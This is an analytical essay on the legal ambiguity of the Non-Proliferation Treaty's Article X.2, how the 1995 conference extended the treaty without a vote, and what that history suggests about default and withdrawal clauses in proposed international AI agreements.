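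The compilation is hard to trace. The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Documents Issued at the Conference* (1995) lists background papers on Articles I to VII, on security assurances and on two regional treaties, but none on Article X.2. One later document appears only as "Note by the Secretariat", so the list does not quite rule out a compilation under another name. The Secretary-General had warned the committee that he could do the work only if the parties paid for it in advance, and the conference was four months away.

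South Africa's Office of the Chief State Law Adviser completed its opinion 12 days after the Assembly's vote. The opinion does not discuss a deadlock, and it is unclear whether the government meant it as a reply to the resolution. The European Union had circulated a paper on the legal aspects of extension in September, before the resolution existed. The official list therefore contains no sign that the parties ever told one another in writing what they thought a failure to decide would mean.

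On 24 January 1995 Nigeria's own representative, Isaac Ayewah, told the other parties that resolution 49/75 F had "settled" the question of the legal interpretations and the possible options, according to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Summary Record of the 3rd Meeting* (1995). But the resolution invited governments to submit their interpretations without deciding which was right, so at most it had settled how they would exchange their views.

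### The parties and the depositary governments

The parties had the best claim to settle what their treaty meant. Under the general rules of treaty interpretation, a later agreement among them on the meaning of Article X.2 would have carried great weight. They could have agreed before the conference, for example, that the treaty would stay in force until they reached a decision. As an interpretation rather than an amendment, such an agreement would not have needed the consent of each nuclear power's parliament, although an opponent might have argued that it was really an amendment.

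Such an agreement would have been difficult because it needed practically every party. Ninety states could extend the treaty, but they could not impose their reading of it on the other 88. The parties also had a poor record of reaching consensus. Two of the four review conferences before 1995 ended without an agreed declaration. The 1985 conference produced one partly through what Dhanapala and Rydell call an "agreement to disagree", with the disputed statements included in the final document. That approach can save a political declaration, but it would not have settled this dispute, because the document would only have recorded that some parties thought the treaty was in force and others thought it had expired.

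Still, after a deadlock the parties might have found it easier to agree that the treaty was in force than to agree how long it should last. Governments that wanted a 25-year term and those that wanted an indefinite one all wanted the treaty to continue, and I expect most of them would have said so.

Governments could also have shown by their conduct that they considered the treaty still in force. If they had kept admitting inspectors, reporting their nuclear material and attending treaty meetings, the case for continuation would have grown stronger each year. But such practice builds up slowly, and a handful of governments that protested from the start could have kept the legal question open.

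The depositary governments could have acted faster but with less authority. A depositary must carry out its administrative duties impartially and has no power to interpret the treaty for the other parties, as Weston's own argument in November 1994 implied. All three depositaries were also campaigning for indefinite extension, so few opponents would have accepted their word on whether the treaty had survived. They could have called the parties back to New York, or implied that the treaty still existed by continuing to accept new members, but other governments would have been free to disagree.

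### The Security Council and the International Court of Justice

The UN Security Council was the only body that could have imposed an answer quickly. It can issue orders that bind all UN members when it finds a threat to international peace, and in January 1992 its members had declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction such a threat. If the conference had failed, the Council could have ordered states to keep observing the treaty until the parties decided.

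Such an order would have created a new duty without settling what Article X.2 meant. It would also have given a new grievance to states that already considered the treaty discriminatory. The Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the same five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. After failing to win 90 votes for an extension, they would have been using nine votes in a body of 15 to tell everyone else to remain without nuclear weapons.

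The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, could have given a more respected answer. One party to the NPT could in principle have sued another, but the court can hear such a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the treaty has no clause that commits them to accept it. The judgment would have bound only those two states.

The other possibility was an advisory opinion. The General Assembly or the Security Council may ask the court about any legal question, and the IAEA may ask about legal questions that arise in its own work. The NPT conference could not request an opinion. An advisory opinion does not bind governments, though one that found the treaty still in force would have been awkward to ignore.

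An answer from the court would also have taken a long time. On the day the Assembly adopted Nigeria's resolution, it also asked the court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The court answered almost 19 months later, on 8 July 1996. If the Assembly had asked about the NPT on the day the conference was due to close, and the court had taken as long, it would have answered in December 1996.

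The nuclear weapons request also showed how much resistance to expect. In its review of the year's legal work, the United Nations called it the most controversial disarmament resolution of 1994. The American delegate told the First Committee that the question was "abstract, hypothetical and essentially political" and that an opinion would have no practical effect. Before April 1995, the United States could have made the same objection to a question about what would happen if the conference failed, but the objection would have been much weaker once the conference had failed.

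One of the judges, Oda, also questioned in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda* whether the nuclear weapons request was proper, because the Assembly seemed to want the court to endorse a legal view it already held. A question about Article X.2 would have been easier to defend against that objection, since governments disagreed about the answer.

Asking the court would also have been risky for the treaty's supporters, since it might have found that the treaty had lapsed. As long as most states behaved as if they were still bound, governments that wanted the treaty to survive would have had good reason not to ask.

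### Safeguards and export rules

Inspections would have been the first practical problem. States without nuclear weapons accept them through separate agreements with the IAEA, which follow a model called INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 26 of the model, an agreement remains in force as long as the state is a party to the NPT. If the NPT lapsed, it would have no parties, and the agreements would end too. A government that declared the treaty expired could therefore have turned inspectors away at the same time, without formally cancelling anything.

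The IAEA would not have had to accept this. Unlike the NPT, the model agreement has a disputes clause. Paragraph 22 lets either side take most disagreements about the agreement to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. To decide whether an agreement was still in force, the tribunal would have had to decide whether the NPT was. This was perhaps the most likely way to get a binding ruling on the NPT's status, but the ruling would have bound only the IAEA and one state. A second tribunal could have reached the opposite conclusion about another state's agreement. Inspectors might also have been locked out while the arbitration went on.

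Some inspections had another legal basis. Iraq had to accept them under Security Council orders issued after the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA had kept a continuous presence there since August 1994. Many Latin American states had promised to accept safeguards under their own regional treaty. Elsewhere, older agreements that the NPT ones had suspended might have revived, but these typically covered only particular plants or shipments. The agency would have lost its right to check all the nuclear material in a country, and checking all of it makes a diversion harder to hide.

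Export controls depended more loosely on the treaty, because a supplier that refused a sale could point to a duty its customer had also accepted. Article III requires safeguards on nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. On 15 December 1994, the day the Assembly adopted Nigeria's resolution, Iran sought support for wider access to nuclear technology. Germany replied for the European Union that export licensing arrangements "derive from obligations under articles I, II and III" of the NPT, according to the UN General Assembly's *90th Meeting* (1994).

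Without the treaty, suppliers could have kept the same rules as national policy. Bunn noted that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of 27 exporting countries, controlled most of the supply and had already gone beyond what the treaty required. He suggested that if its members promised to keep their restrictions even after the NPT ended, some developing countries might see less point in ending it. But the suppliers would have lost legitimacy. Bunn doubted that they could have won such wide cooperation without the treaty's rule behind them, and a cartel of exporters acting on its own authority would have been easier to denounce and undercut.

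A failed conference in May 1995 would also have come at a bad time for the former Soviet republics. Ukraine had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons and joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state only in December 1994. Its accession allowed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), between the United States and the republics that had inherited Soviet strategic weapons, to enter into force. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Romania's delegate told the January 1995 session that the NPT had been essential to keeping three of the former republics non-nuclear. A lapse would not have given Ukraine a usable arsenal, because it had made other promises and depended on Western and Russian goodwill. But a failed conference would have put one of its commitments in doubt while warheads were still on its soil.

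### Keeping a weapons option open

Bunn feared that a two-year extension would lead unsure governments to plan for weapons, and that "keeping the nuclear option open" could become a common strategy among the many states with the necessary skills and industry. In January 1995, Ecuador's delegate similarly argued that extending the treaty for any single fixed period would encourage states to plan for weapons after it expired.

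As Kranich pointed out in 1967, much of this preparation would be lawful. Even a government that does not want the bomb can train more specialists and put off decisions that would be hard to reverse. Its neighbour sees this, cannot tell caution from intent, and does the same. Both could then build a weapon sooner, and each has more reason to fear the other.

A deadlock could have set this off without a lapse. The ICJ took 19 months to give its opinion on nuclear weapons, not much less than the two years that worried Bunn, and nobody would have known in advance what the court would say about the treaty. But a deadlock would have set no date on which everyone expected to be free of the treaty, so preparing would have been less urgent. The effect would probably have been weaker than that of a short extension, at least while most governments kept saying that the treaty was in force.

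Bunn's own evidence also suggests that restraint did not depend on the treaty's legal status alone. He lists Argentina and Brazil among the countries that pulled back from weapons programmes under the influence of the NPT and the pressure it justified, although neither had joined when he wrote. Trade restrictions, alliances and the cost of a weapons programme would all have lasted for a while after a failed conference. His warning is most convincing for a few tense regions, such as the Korean peninsula, where he thought South Korea and Japan might eventually feel driven to reconsider if North Korea stayed outside full inspections.

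### The 2025 dispute over sanctions on Iran

Thirty years after the conference, governments disagreed over whether an international instrument had ended, even though its text specified what would happen by default. In July 2015 the Security Council adopted resolution 2231, which endorsed a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The deal's other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The resolution conditionally lifted earlier UN sanctions on Iran.

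Resolution 2231 contained two defaults. Under the first, known as snapback, any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The earlier sanctions resolutions would then apply again unless the Council adopted a new resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because Russia or China could not stop sanctions from returning, while any permanent member could veto the new resolution. Under the second default, resolution 2231 would end on 18 October 2025 and the Council would close the matter if the sanctions had not returned by then.

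On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which failed with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months to allow time for talks, and lost by the same margin. The 30 days ran out at midnight GMT on 27 September.

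The three European governments and the United States held that the sanctions had returned at that moment, because states in the deal had given notice and 30 days had passed without a new resolution. Iran, Russia and China held that the notice was void. They argued that the Europeans had no right to invoke snapback because they had not kept their own side of the deal or properly used its procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020. If the notice was void, the second default applied rather than the first, so on 18 October Iran, Russia and China declared that resolution 2231 had expired.

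The European reading fits the resolution better. The resolution required a notice from a participant that believed there was serious non-performance, and it set no conditions on that participant's own record. The objection had some basis, though, because the text of the deal, which was annexed to the resolution, called for a complaining state to describe its efforts to exhaust the disputes procedure. A similar dispute arose in 2020, when the United States tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal. Most of the Council, including the three European governments, replied that the United States was no longer a participant.

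No court had automatic authority to decide the matter in 2025, and none would have had it in 1995. Each government acted on its own view. The European Union reimposed its sanctions at the end of September, while Russia and China refused to recognise the UN measures.

The written defaults in resolution 2231 still narrowed the argument. Both sides accepted that a valid notice, followed by 30 days without a new resolution, would bring the sanctions back, and that without a valid notice the resolution would end on 18 October. They disagreed about whether the notice was valid. Under Article X.2, governments would have had to argue about what the default was. The weak point in resolution 2231 was its trigger, which depended on one side accusing the other and so gave the accused a reason to challenge the accuser's standing. A default that takes effect on a set date, like the automatic renewal Italy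 proposed in 1967, leaves much less to dispute. The comparison is limited because resolution 2231 dealt with sanctions between adversaries, while most parties to the NPT wanted their treaty to last.

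## How the conference extended the treaty without a vote

Because the 1995 conference reached a decision, no government had to argue about what would have happened to the treaty without one. By early May the supporters of indefinite extension had enough signatures to win a vote, but their opponents could still insist on holding one. Jayantha Dhanapala, the conference president, wanted a text that the supporters would accept and the opponents would not block, and he built it from ideas in a South African speech.

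### South Africa's proposal

South Africa settled its position in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April, two weeks before the conference opened. According to du Preez, who was there, the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, preferred a limited extension, and his adviser Abdul Minty wanted a single fixed period. The deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, thought the treaty too important to risk on either option. He proposed supporting indefinite extension along with a set of principles on disarmament and non-proliferation that would carry moral weight without putting the treaty's existence in doubt. Peter Goosen and du Preez drafted the principles overnight.

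The United States had lobbied for South Africa's support, including through letters to Nelson Mandela in February from President Clinton and the retired general Colin Powell. Du Preez says the letters did not directly influence the South African government's position but did prompt the Pretoria meeting. They may therefore have brought the question to Mbeki without determining his answer. *A subtle call to greatness*, a scholarly article on American diplomacy at the conference, gives the United States more of the credit and argues that its delegation outmanoeuvred the opposition.

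Nzo announced the position on 19 April. He told the conference that the principles would serve as a "lodestar" and a "yardstick" for measuring what each state had achieved, without amending the treaty. He also proposed stronger treaty reviews and warned that a simple majority vote would weaken the treaty. The speech gave supporters of indefinite extension an important non-aligned ally. States that feared losing their leverage over the nuclear powers could hope to judge those powers against a written standard at every review.

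### The President's Consultations

Dhanapala asked the South Africans to turn the speech into a draft. In the second week he began negotiating it with 25 delegations, in a group known as the President's Consultations. All five nuclear powers took part, as did Indonesia, Iran and Malaysia, which wanted a rolling extension. The published lists differ on one member, which was Senegal according to Dhanapala and Rydell and Nigeria according to Rauf and Johnson. The coordinators of the main political groups reported back to their members, so states outside the group could follow the talks.

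Several of the most likely objectors therefore helped write the texts. They were willing to, Rauf and Johnson explain, because most non-aligned leaders by then thought indefinite extension was inevitable and saw South Africa's proposal as their only hope of leverage. The nuclear powers, led by the United States, recognised that new language on disarmament would make the extension easier to obtain.

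Dhanapala split the South African draft into two decisions. The first strengthened the review process. Preparatory meetings would normally last ten working days, take place in each of the three years before a review conference, and deal with substance as well as procedure. Review conferences would "look forward as well as back".

The second decision contained the principles, which called for a treaty by 1996 banning all nuclear tests, an early agreement to stop producing material for nuclear weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals. Only the test ban had a deadline, and Malaysia's delegate later complained that the nuclear powers, "seemingly confident of numbers", had rejected others.

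Indonesia wanted the texts linked more closely. Its foreign minister, Ali Alatas, came to New York after the Bandung meeting and discussed this with Dhanapala on 5 May. Three days later Indonesia proposed adding specific disarmament objectives to the decision on reviews. The negotiators instead put objectives in the other decision, which became "Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament", and instructed the preparatory meetings to consider them. Dhanapala also mentioned both decisions in the preamble to a third, on the extension, which he presented when the first two were almost finished.

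### The bargain with the Arab states

On 9 May, when the three decisions were nearly ready, 14 Arab states introduced their own resolution. It expressed deep concern about Israel's nuclear facilities, which were not under international safeguards, and called on Israel to join the treaty without delay. Egypt had told the United States in 1994 that it would not support even a long extension unless Israel first took a concrete step towards joining.

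The United States refused to single out Israel, arguing that this might damage the Middle East peace process. The negotiators also could not agree to name Israel alongside Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, the region's other non-parties. Iraq's delegate later called it "bizarre and risible" to equate those three with Israel.

Any one Arab state could have prevented the conference from extending the treaty without a vote. Egypt's ambassador, Nabil Elaraby, asked Dhanapala to take over the talks, and Dhanapala obtained another 24 hours from the conference. The compromise text called on all Middle Eastern states outside the treaty to join it, without naming any. The Arab states would not sponsor this weaker text, so the three depositary governments did, which gave it more authority. On the morning of 11 May, Iran objected to the wording on the peace process, and the other delegations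 waited about two hours for a solution.

Dhanapala believes the conference needed this resolution to extend the treaty without a vote. He is probably right, since Syria and Egypt had strong reasons to object. But the supporters of indefinite extension could have held a vote and expected to win it, so the Arab states had bargaining power mainly because those supporters wanted to avoid one.

### The words "as a majority exists"

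In Dhanapala's draft of 7 May, the conference decided "by consensus" that a majority existed for indefinite extension. Some states objected to "by consensus" because it implied that every party wanted indefinite extension, when they could accept only that most did. The phrase had been removed by 9 May. The final version, the United Nations' *Extension of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), contains the conference's decision that, "as a majority exists" for indefinite extension, the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely".

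Dhanapala calls this "a simple statement of fact". The Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) describes it as an ingenious way of getting consensus that a majority existed. A government that still preferred a 25-year rolling extension could let the sentence pass without changing its position.

The conference met to adopt the decisions at 12.10 p.m. on 11 May. According to the record of the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference, Dhanapala read out Article X.2, listed the three existing proposals and how many sponsors each had, and said it was clear that a majority existed. He then asked whether anyone objected to adopting the three decisions without a vote. Nobody did, and the conference adopted them together. Dhanapala announced that the sponsors of the earlier proposals would not pursue them. A few minutes later the conference adopted the Middle East resolution in the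 same way.

Under Article X.2, the decision "shall be taken by a majority of the Parties". The formula "as a majority exists" does not quite satisfy this on its own, because it presents the majority as the reason for the decision, not as the body that makes it. If 111 governments had written to Dhanapala in favour of indefinite extension but the conference had adopted nothing, a majority would have existed without a decision.

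The conference could extend the treaty without a vote because Article X.2 requires a majority but not a ballot. The rules of procedure called for an attempt at general agreement before any vote, and Kimball and Rydell write that the parties wanted a consensus if they could get one. When Dhanapala asked for objections and heard none, the parties present made the decision together. The 174 parties still taking part were far more than the 90 needed for a majority.

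Canada's proposal for indefinite extension had 111 sponsors, which is good evidence that those governments wanted it. Their signatures were not a decision, because they came before the conference decided and supported a different text from the one it adopted. But they add to the evidence from the states' silence, which on its own might show only that they chose not to object. Together, the sponsorships and the lack of objections make a strong case that a majority both favoured indefinite extension and adopted it.

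Du Preez doubts that the list proved so much. He writes that Canada did not make it public, that many non-aligned signatories would probably have voted against indefinite extension, and that some delegates privately admitted signing without instructions from their capitals. The list was less secret than he suggests, since Rauf and Johnson report that the conference heard the names in a plenary meeting on 5 May. His point about instructions is harder to dismiss. Even so, the majority would have disappeared only if about one sponsor in five had been insincere, and no sponsor spoke up when Dhanapala declared that a majority existed.

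The decision also states that the conference was "quorate in accordance with article X,2", although that article does not set a quorum. This presumably means that at least 90 parties were present, since fewer could not have made the decision.

Delegates could also have objected that Dhanapala's text came after the 5 May deadline, since the rules required 90 votes to consider a late proposal. But the same rules gave him time to seek general agreement, and he produced the text through that process. Nobody raised the deadline when he presented it for adoption.

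### What delegates said afterwards

After the adoption, delegates explained their positions, some at the same meeting and others that afternoon, as the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995) shows. The table gives the statements most relevant to whether there was a majority.

| State | Position on indefinite extension | Comment on the majority or the procedure |
|---|---|---|
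| Syria | Could not agree unless Israel joined the treaty | Referred to the majority's decision |
| Jordan | Still preferred the rolling extension | Deferred to the majority |
| Malaysia | Preferred fixed periods | Denied that there was consensus and wanted a secret ballot |
| Nigeria | Unable to support it | Would not stand in the majority's way |
| Egypt | Could not support it while Israel stayed outside | Said the conference had shown majority support |
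| Iran | Called it "conditional" | Said that a majority had eventually emerged |
| Iraq | Would have voted against it | Said the procedure did not conform to Article X.2 |
| Libya | Opposed any extension | None |
| China | Welcomed it | Called the decision "unanimous" |

China was right that no party had objected, although some parties disagreed with the result, as Malaysia said. Malaysia's statement did not contradict the decision, which does not mention consensus or unanimity.

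Most of the critics also confirmed that a majority existed, which was the one fact the decision relied on. Syria, Jordan, Nigeria, Egypt and Iran all referred to a majority, although they disliked what it had chosen. Lebanon entered a reservation because Israel remained outside the treaty. If the conference had counted Lebanon, Syria, Malaysia, Nigeria, Egypt, Iraq and Libya as voting no, 167 other parties would have remained.

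Only Iraq directly challenged the procedure. Its delegate said the procedure violated "the letter and spirit" of Article X.2 because there had been no proper vote. He also complained of "the tyranny of the majority", which weakened his case because Article X.2 gives the decision to the majority.

Iraq's challenge also came too late, because the conference had already decided by the afternoon. If its delegate had objected when Dhanapala asked, the conference would have had to vote or keep negotiating. The later statements put each government's disagreement on record but could not reverse the decision or exempt anyone from it. States had accepted majority rule on the treaty's duration when they joined.

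The opponents had good reasons not to object in time. They would probably have lost a vote, and might have lost the other decisions as well. Kenya's delegate, who had hoped for a 25-year extension, said that his government would have sponsored indefinite extension if that decision had been packaged with the others from the start.

Two delegates touched on what might have happened without a decision. The Algerian delegate said his country had joined the treaty when its validity "was nearing expiration", while the Bangladeshi delegate said the treaty's continuance "was never at stake". Neither gave a legal argument, but even on the day of the decision the parties described the alternative differently.

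On 12 May the conference failed to agree on a final declaration about how well the parties had carried out the treaty, mainly because of differences over disarmament. This did not affect the extension, which the conference had adopted separately the day before.

### Whether the extension was conditional

Iran's delegate called the result a "conditional indefinite extension" and described the other two decisions as "part and parcel" of it. Indonesia's delegate said the three decisions were equally important and formed a package. Belize supported indefinite extension but compared the nuclear powers to trustees, and said the other states could revoke the trust if its terms were broken.

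The wording of the extension decision counts against these statements if they are read as legal claims. The decision gives one reason for extending the treaty, that a majority exists, and names no event that would end the extension. The preamble mentions the other two decisions only by "emphasizing" them. Drafters who wanted a condition would normally have written "provided that" or "subject to".

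According to the official record, the conference adopted all three decisions at once, although the Acronym Institute reports that many people have also argued that the extension was conditional because the conference adopted the other two first. Adopting them together supports Indonesia's description of them as a package, but it does not make one a legal condition of another, since governments can exchange a binding commitment for a political promise.

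Graham's objection that the conference could choose only a duration would also have applied to a legal condition. Someone would also have had to judge whether the nuclear powers had met the condition, and the package gave no one that job. If the test ban had missed its deadline, some governments could have declared the treaty over while others continued to apply it. Nzo had told the conference that ending the treaty by placing conditions on its future was "not an acceptable option".

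Dhanapala says the extension was legally binding and the other two decisions were politically binding, but adds that he did not mean the political commitments were optional. Rauf and Johnson call the decisions "interlinked but not conditional," meaning that breaking those commitments could weaken support for the treaty but not undo its permanence.

The political argument for a connection is much stronger. Rauf and Johnson estimate that the decisions on principles and reviews persuaded perhaps a third of the parties to accept indefinite extension without a vote. Graham later warned that failing to keep the promises, especially on reducing nuclear weapons, would "endanger the permanent status of the NPT". Since he did not think the conference could attach legal conditions, he probably meant that governments might abandon the treaty.

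Supporters of indefinite extension already had the votes, but the package let them avoid holding one. This mattered because a contested ballot would have left dozens of governments publicly outvoted on a permanent commitment. Many of those governments let the decision pass because of what they had been promised, and they could reasonably complain if the nuclear powers did not deliver. In protest, they could refuse new obligations or even try to withdraw under Article X.1, but they could not claim that the treaty had lapsed.

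Complaints soon followed. Under the principles, the nuclear powers were to exercise "utmost restraint" in testing until a ban was in force. China tested a weapon on 15 May, four days after the decision, and France announced in June that it would resume testing. In 1998 a preparatory meeting failed, partly because the United States and Egypt disagreed about the status of the Middle East resolution. The Acronym Institute wrote in 2000 that the nuclear powers seemed to regret having agreed to so much.

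### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties were still arguing about the 1995 promises when they met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Under the agenda, reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), they were to take the 1995 decisions and the Middle East resolution into account. The United Nations reported that Iraq, speaking for the Arab states, had complained at a preparatory meeting about the lack of progress on that resolution. According to a working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commitments from earlier review conferences "remain valid and should be implemented in full".

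An early draft of the 2026 outcome document included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. China and Algeria had made much the same point on 11 May 1995. The fourth revision omitted that principle, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. InDepthNews (2026) reports that the text also no longer reaffirmed the 1995, 2000 and 2010 commitments but merely "recalled" them. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), however, describes the failed document as reaffirming them.

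Whichever description is better, the conference did not adopt the document, and the deletion had no effect on the 1995 decision. But losing that sentence was bound to deepen the suspicion that the nuclear powers had obtained a permanent treaty without accepting a real duty to disarm. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that many states without nuclear weapons blamed lobbying by the nuclear-armed states for a series of late cuts to the draft.

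In the final dispute, the United States wanted the document to refer explicitly to Iran's failure to comply with its safeguards obligations, and Iran refused. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to submit the text for adoption. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, compares this with the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022, which also involved a single regional issue. Elbahtimy thinks other disagreements could have blocked the document even without the dispute over Iran.

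Dhanapala in 1995 and Viet in 2026 both needed agreement from governments that could block it. In 1995, an objection would probably have led to a vote that the objectors expected to lose. But review conferences have traditionally avoided voting on their final documents, so in 2026 an objector could stop the document without facing a majority decision.

The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to fail, which had never happened before. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026) argues that the treaty keeps its legal force but loses political legitimacy when its members treat disarmament and non-proliferation as separate obligations. Dhanapala drew a similar distinction between the legal and political parts of the 1995 package.

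Du Preez points out that under a 25-year rolling extension, the parties would have had to decide the treaty's duration again at the conference held in 2022, and he thinks they might not have been able to agree. A deadlock there would have ended the treaty only if each new period had needed a majority in favour.

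## How to write the default outcome into an AI agreement

The NPT's drafters required the parties to decide in Article X.2 but left out what would happen if they did not. An international AI agreement could easily repeat the omission. Governments and researchers have already written several texts for such agreements, and some have the same gap.

### What existing texts provide

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties undertake to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The final clauses set no term and schedule no decision on renewal, so the convention would continue indefinitely. A party may leave at any time without giving a reason, on three to four months' notice. A conference of the parties can discuss problems and propose amendments, but the convention would continue even if the conference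 failed to agree. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. By June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* had recorded 21 signatures and one ratification, by the European Union.

An easy exit from the Council of Europe's text does little harm, because the text does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use. A state that left would gain no obvious military advantage, and its rivals would have little reason to follow.

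The default outcome matters more when an agreement limits the most powerful AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes such limits. The institute warns that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. The draft would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed.

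This agreement would be "of unlimited duration", the phrase both superpowers had wanted in the NPT. A member could leave by citing extraordinary events, as under Article X.1, but only with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or even bomb its facilities. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one departure might set off a race.

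The members would never vote on whether to continue the agreement. They would meet every three years to review it, but only an Executive Council could amend it, by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China. If one wanted to relax the limits and the other did not, the limits would stay. So the default is clear, but the other members would have no say in ending the agreement. Switzerland's 1967 objection to a permanent treaty would apply with some force.

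An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), similarly lets a state withdraw in an emergency with six months' notice and does not require it to give up its chips.

A joint laboratory needs a different kind of clause, because its members would own something together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), an exploratory note from a research group, includes a draft treaty for one. The laboratory would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the note as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The treaty would be an "interim arrangement", and its members would make "definitive arrangements" within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

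The draft has no withdrawal clause and no rule for what happens if the members miss that deadline. As with Article X.2, a lawyer could argue either that the arrangement ends at the deadline or that it lasts until something replaces it, because "interim" could mean either.

Forethought took its model from Intelsat, the organisation that governments created in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's founders had dealt with this problem, since their first agreement was also an interim one. Article XV, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), kept it in effect "until the entry into force of the definitive arrangements". The parties aimed to have those arrangements in force by 1 January 1970. They met in Washington in February and March 1969 for the *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive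 Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969), but the operating agreement accompanying the final *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* did not open for signature until 20 August 1971, more than 19 months after the target date. Intelsat kept operating under the interim agreement in the meantime. A similar sentence in Forethought's draft would protect a joint AI laboratory in the same way.

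Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a five-year cap on the computing power used to train AI, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they "may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it". It is unclear what would happen if they agreed on neither. Finke also writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", which suggests it would lapse, but then the parties would not need to agree to terminate it. The paper is not meant as treaty text, but a negotiator who copied these sentences into a treaty would recreate the dispute over Article X.2.

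The table sets these texts beside New START, a nuclear arms treaty with a fixed term.

| Text | Duration | If members reach no decision | How one member can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | No term stated | Continues, since no decision is due | After three to four months, without a reason |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Continues, since no decision is due | On 12 months' notice, citing extraordinary events and giving up its AI chips |
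| Forethought draft | Interim, until 2045 at the latest | Not stated | No clause |
| Finke's proposal | Five years, with a possible two more | Unclear | On four months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Interim | Continues until replaced | On three months' notice |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with up to five more | Ends | On three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |

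### New START's fixed term

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Its duration clause, quoted in the New Paradigms Forum's *“New START” Eliminates Arms Limits For Seven Years*, kept the treaty in force "for 10 years" unless a later agreement replaced it. According to the US Department of Defense, the two governments could agree to extend it "for no more than five years".

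On 3 February 2021, two days before New START's first term ran out, the United States and Russia extended the treaty for the full period it allowed. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending implementation. In September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

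Unlike Article X.2, this clause could be read only one way. Everyone knew years in advance when the treaty would end and that its terms allowed no further extension. A clause this clear can prevent a dispute over whether a treaty is still in force, but it cannot make governments want to keep the treaty, and here the limits did not stay in place. For the treaty's last three years, one of its two parties was not implementing it, and when that party offered to keep the central limits, the other did not take up the offer.

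The cap on extensions also had a drawback. After 2021, even if both governments had wanted to renew New START, they would have needed a new agreement. Its predecessor, the 2002 Moscow Treaty, was more flexible. According to the text in Outlook India, it was to last "until December 31, 2012" and the parties could extend it by agreement, with no stated maximum.

### The case for each default

An end date suits a technology that changes quickly. Most proposals limit the computing used to train a model, because inspectors can measure it, but any figure soon goes out of date. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data will make models trained at their limit more capable over time. Forethought's draft, which appeared about two months later and has a different aim, would require permission only above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit Scher and colleagues propose. If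 an agreement continued by default and its members could not agree on a new figure, the old one might no longer restrain anyone. An end date would at least force them to reconsider it.

An agreement that lapses by default can also be easier to join. Some governments that would refuse a permanent limit might accept one for five years, much as Italy wanted a renewable term for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. Weaker members may value an end date as leverage over the leading AI powers.

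The main argument against making lapse the default is that states prepare for an end date, as Robert Kranich told the Italians in 1967. Finke expects the same of AI developers. If they were confident that the parties would not renew the agreement, they could use the remaining time to prepare for larger projects. Companies and lobbyists would also know when to concentrate their pressure on governments.

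States could take advantage of a lapse much faster under an AI agreement than under the NPT, because a state released from the NPT would still have had to produce a bomb. An AI agreement might leave thousands of chips in monitored data centres, running existing models for permitted purposes, and their owners could start using them for training the day after a lapse. Even a state that had to build a new data centre might not need long, since Finke puts the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far at about four months. Each member would have to worry that its rivals had already planned their first large training run.

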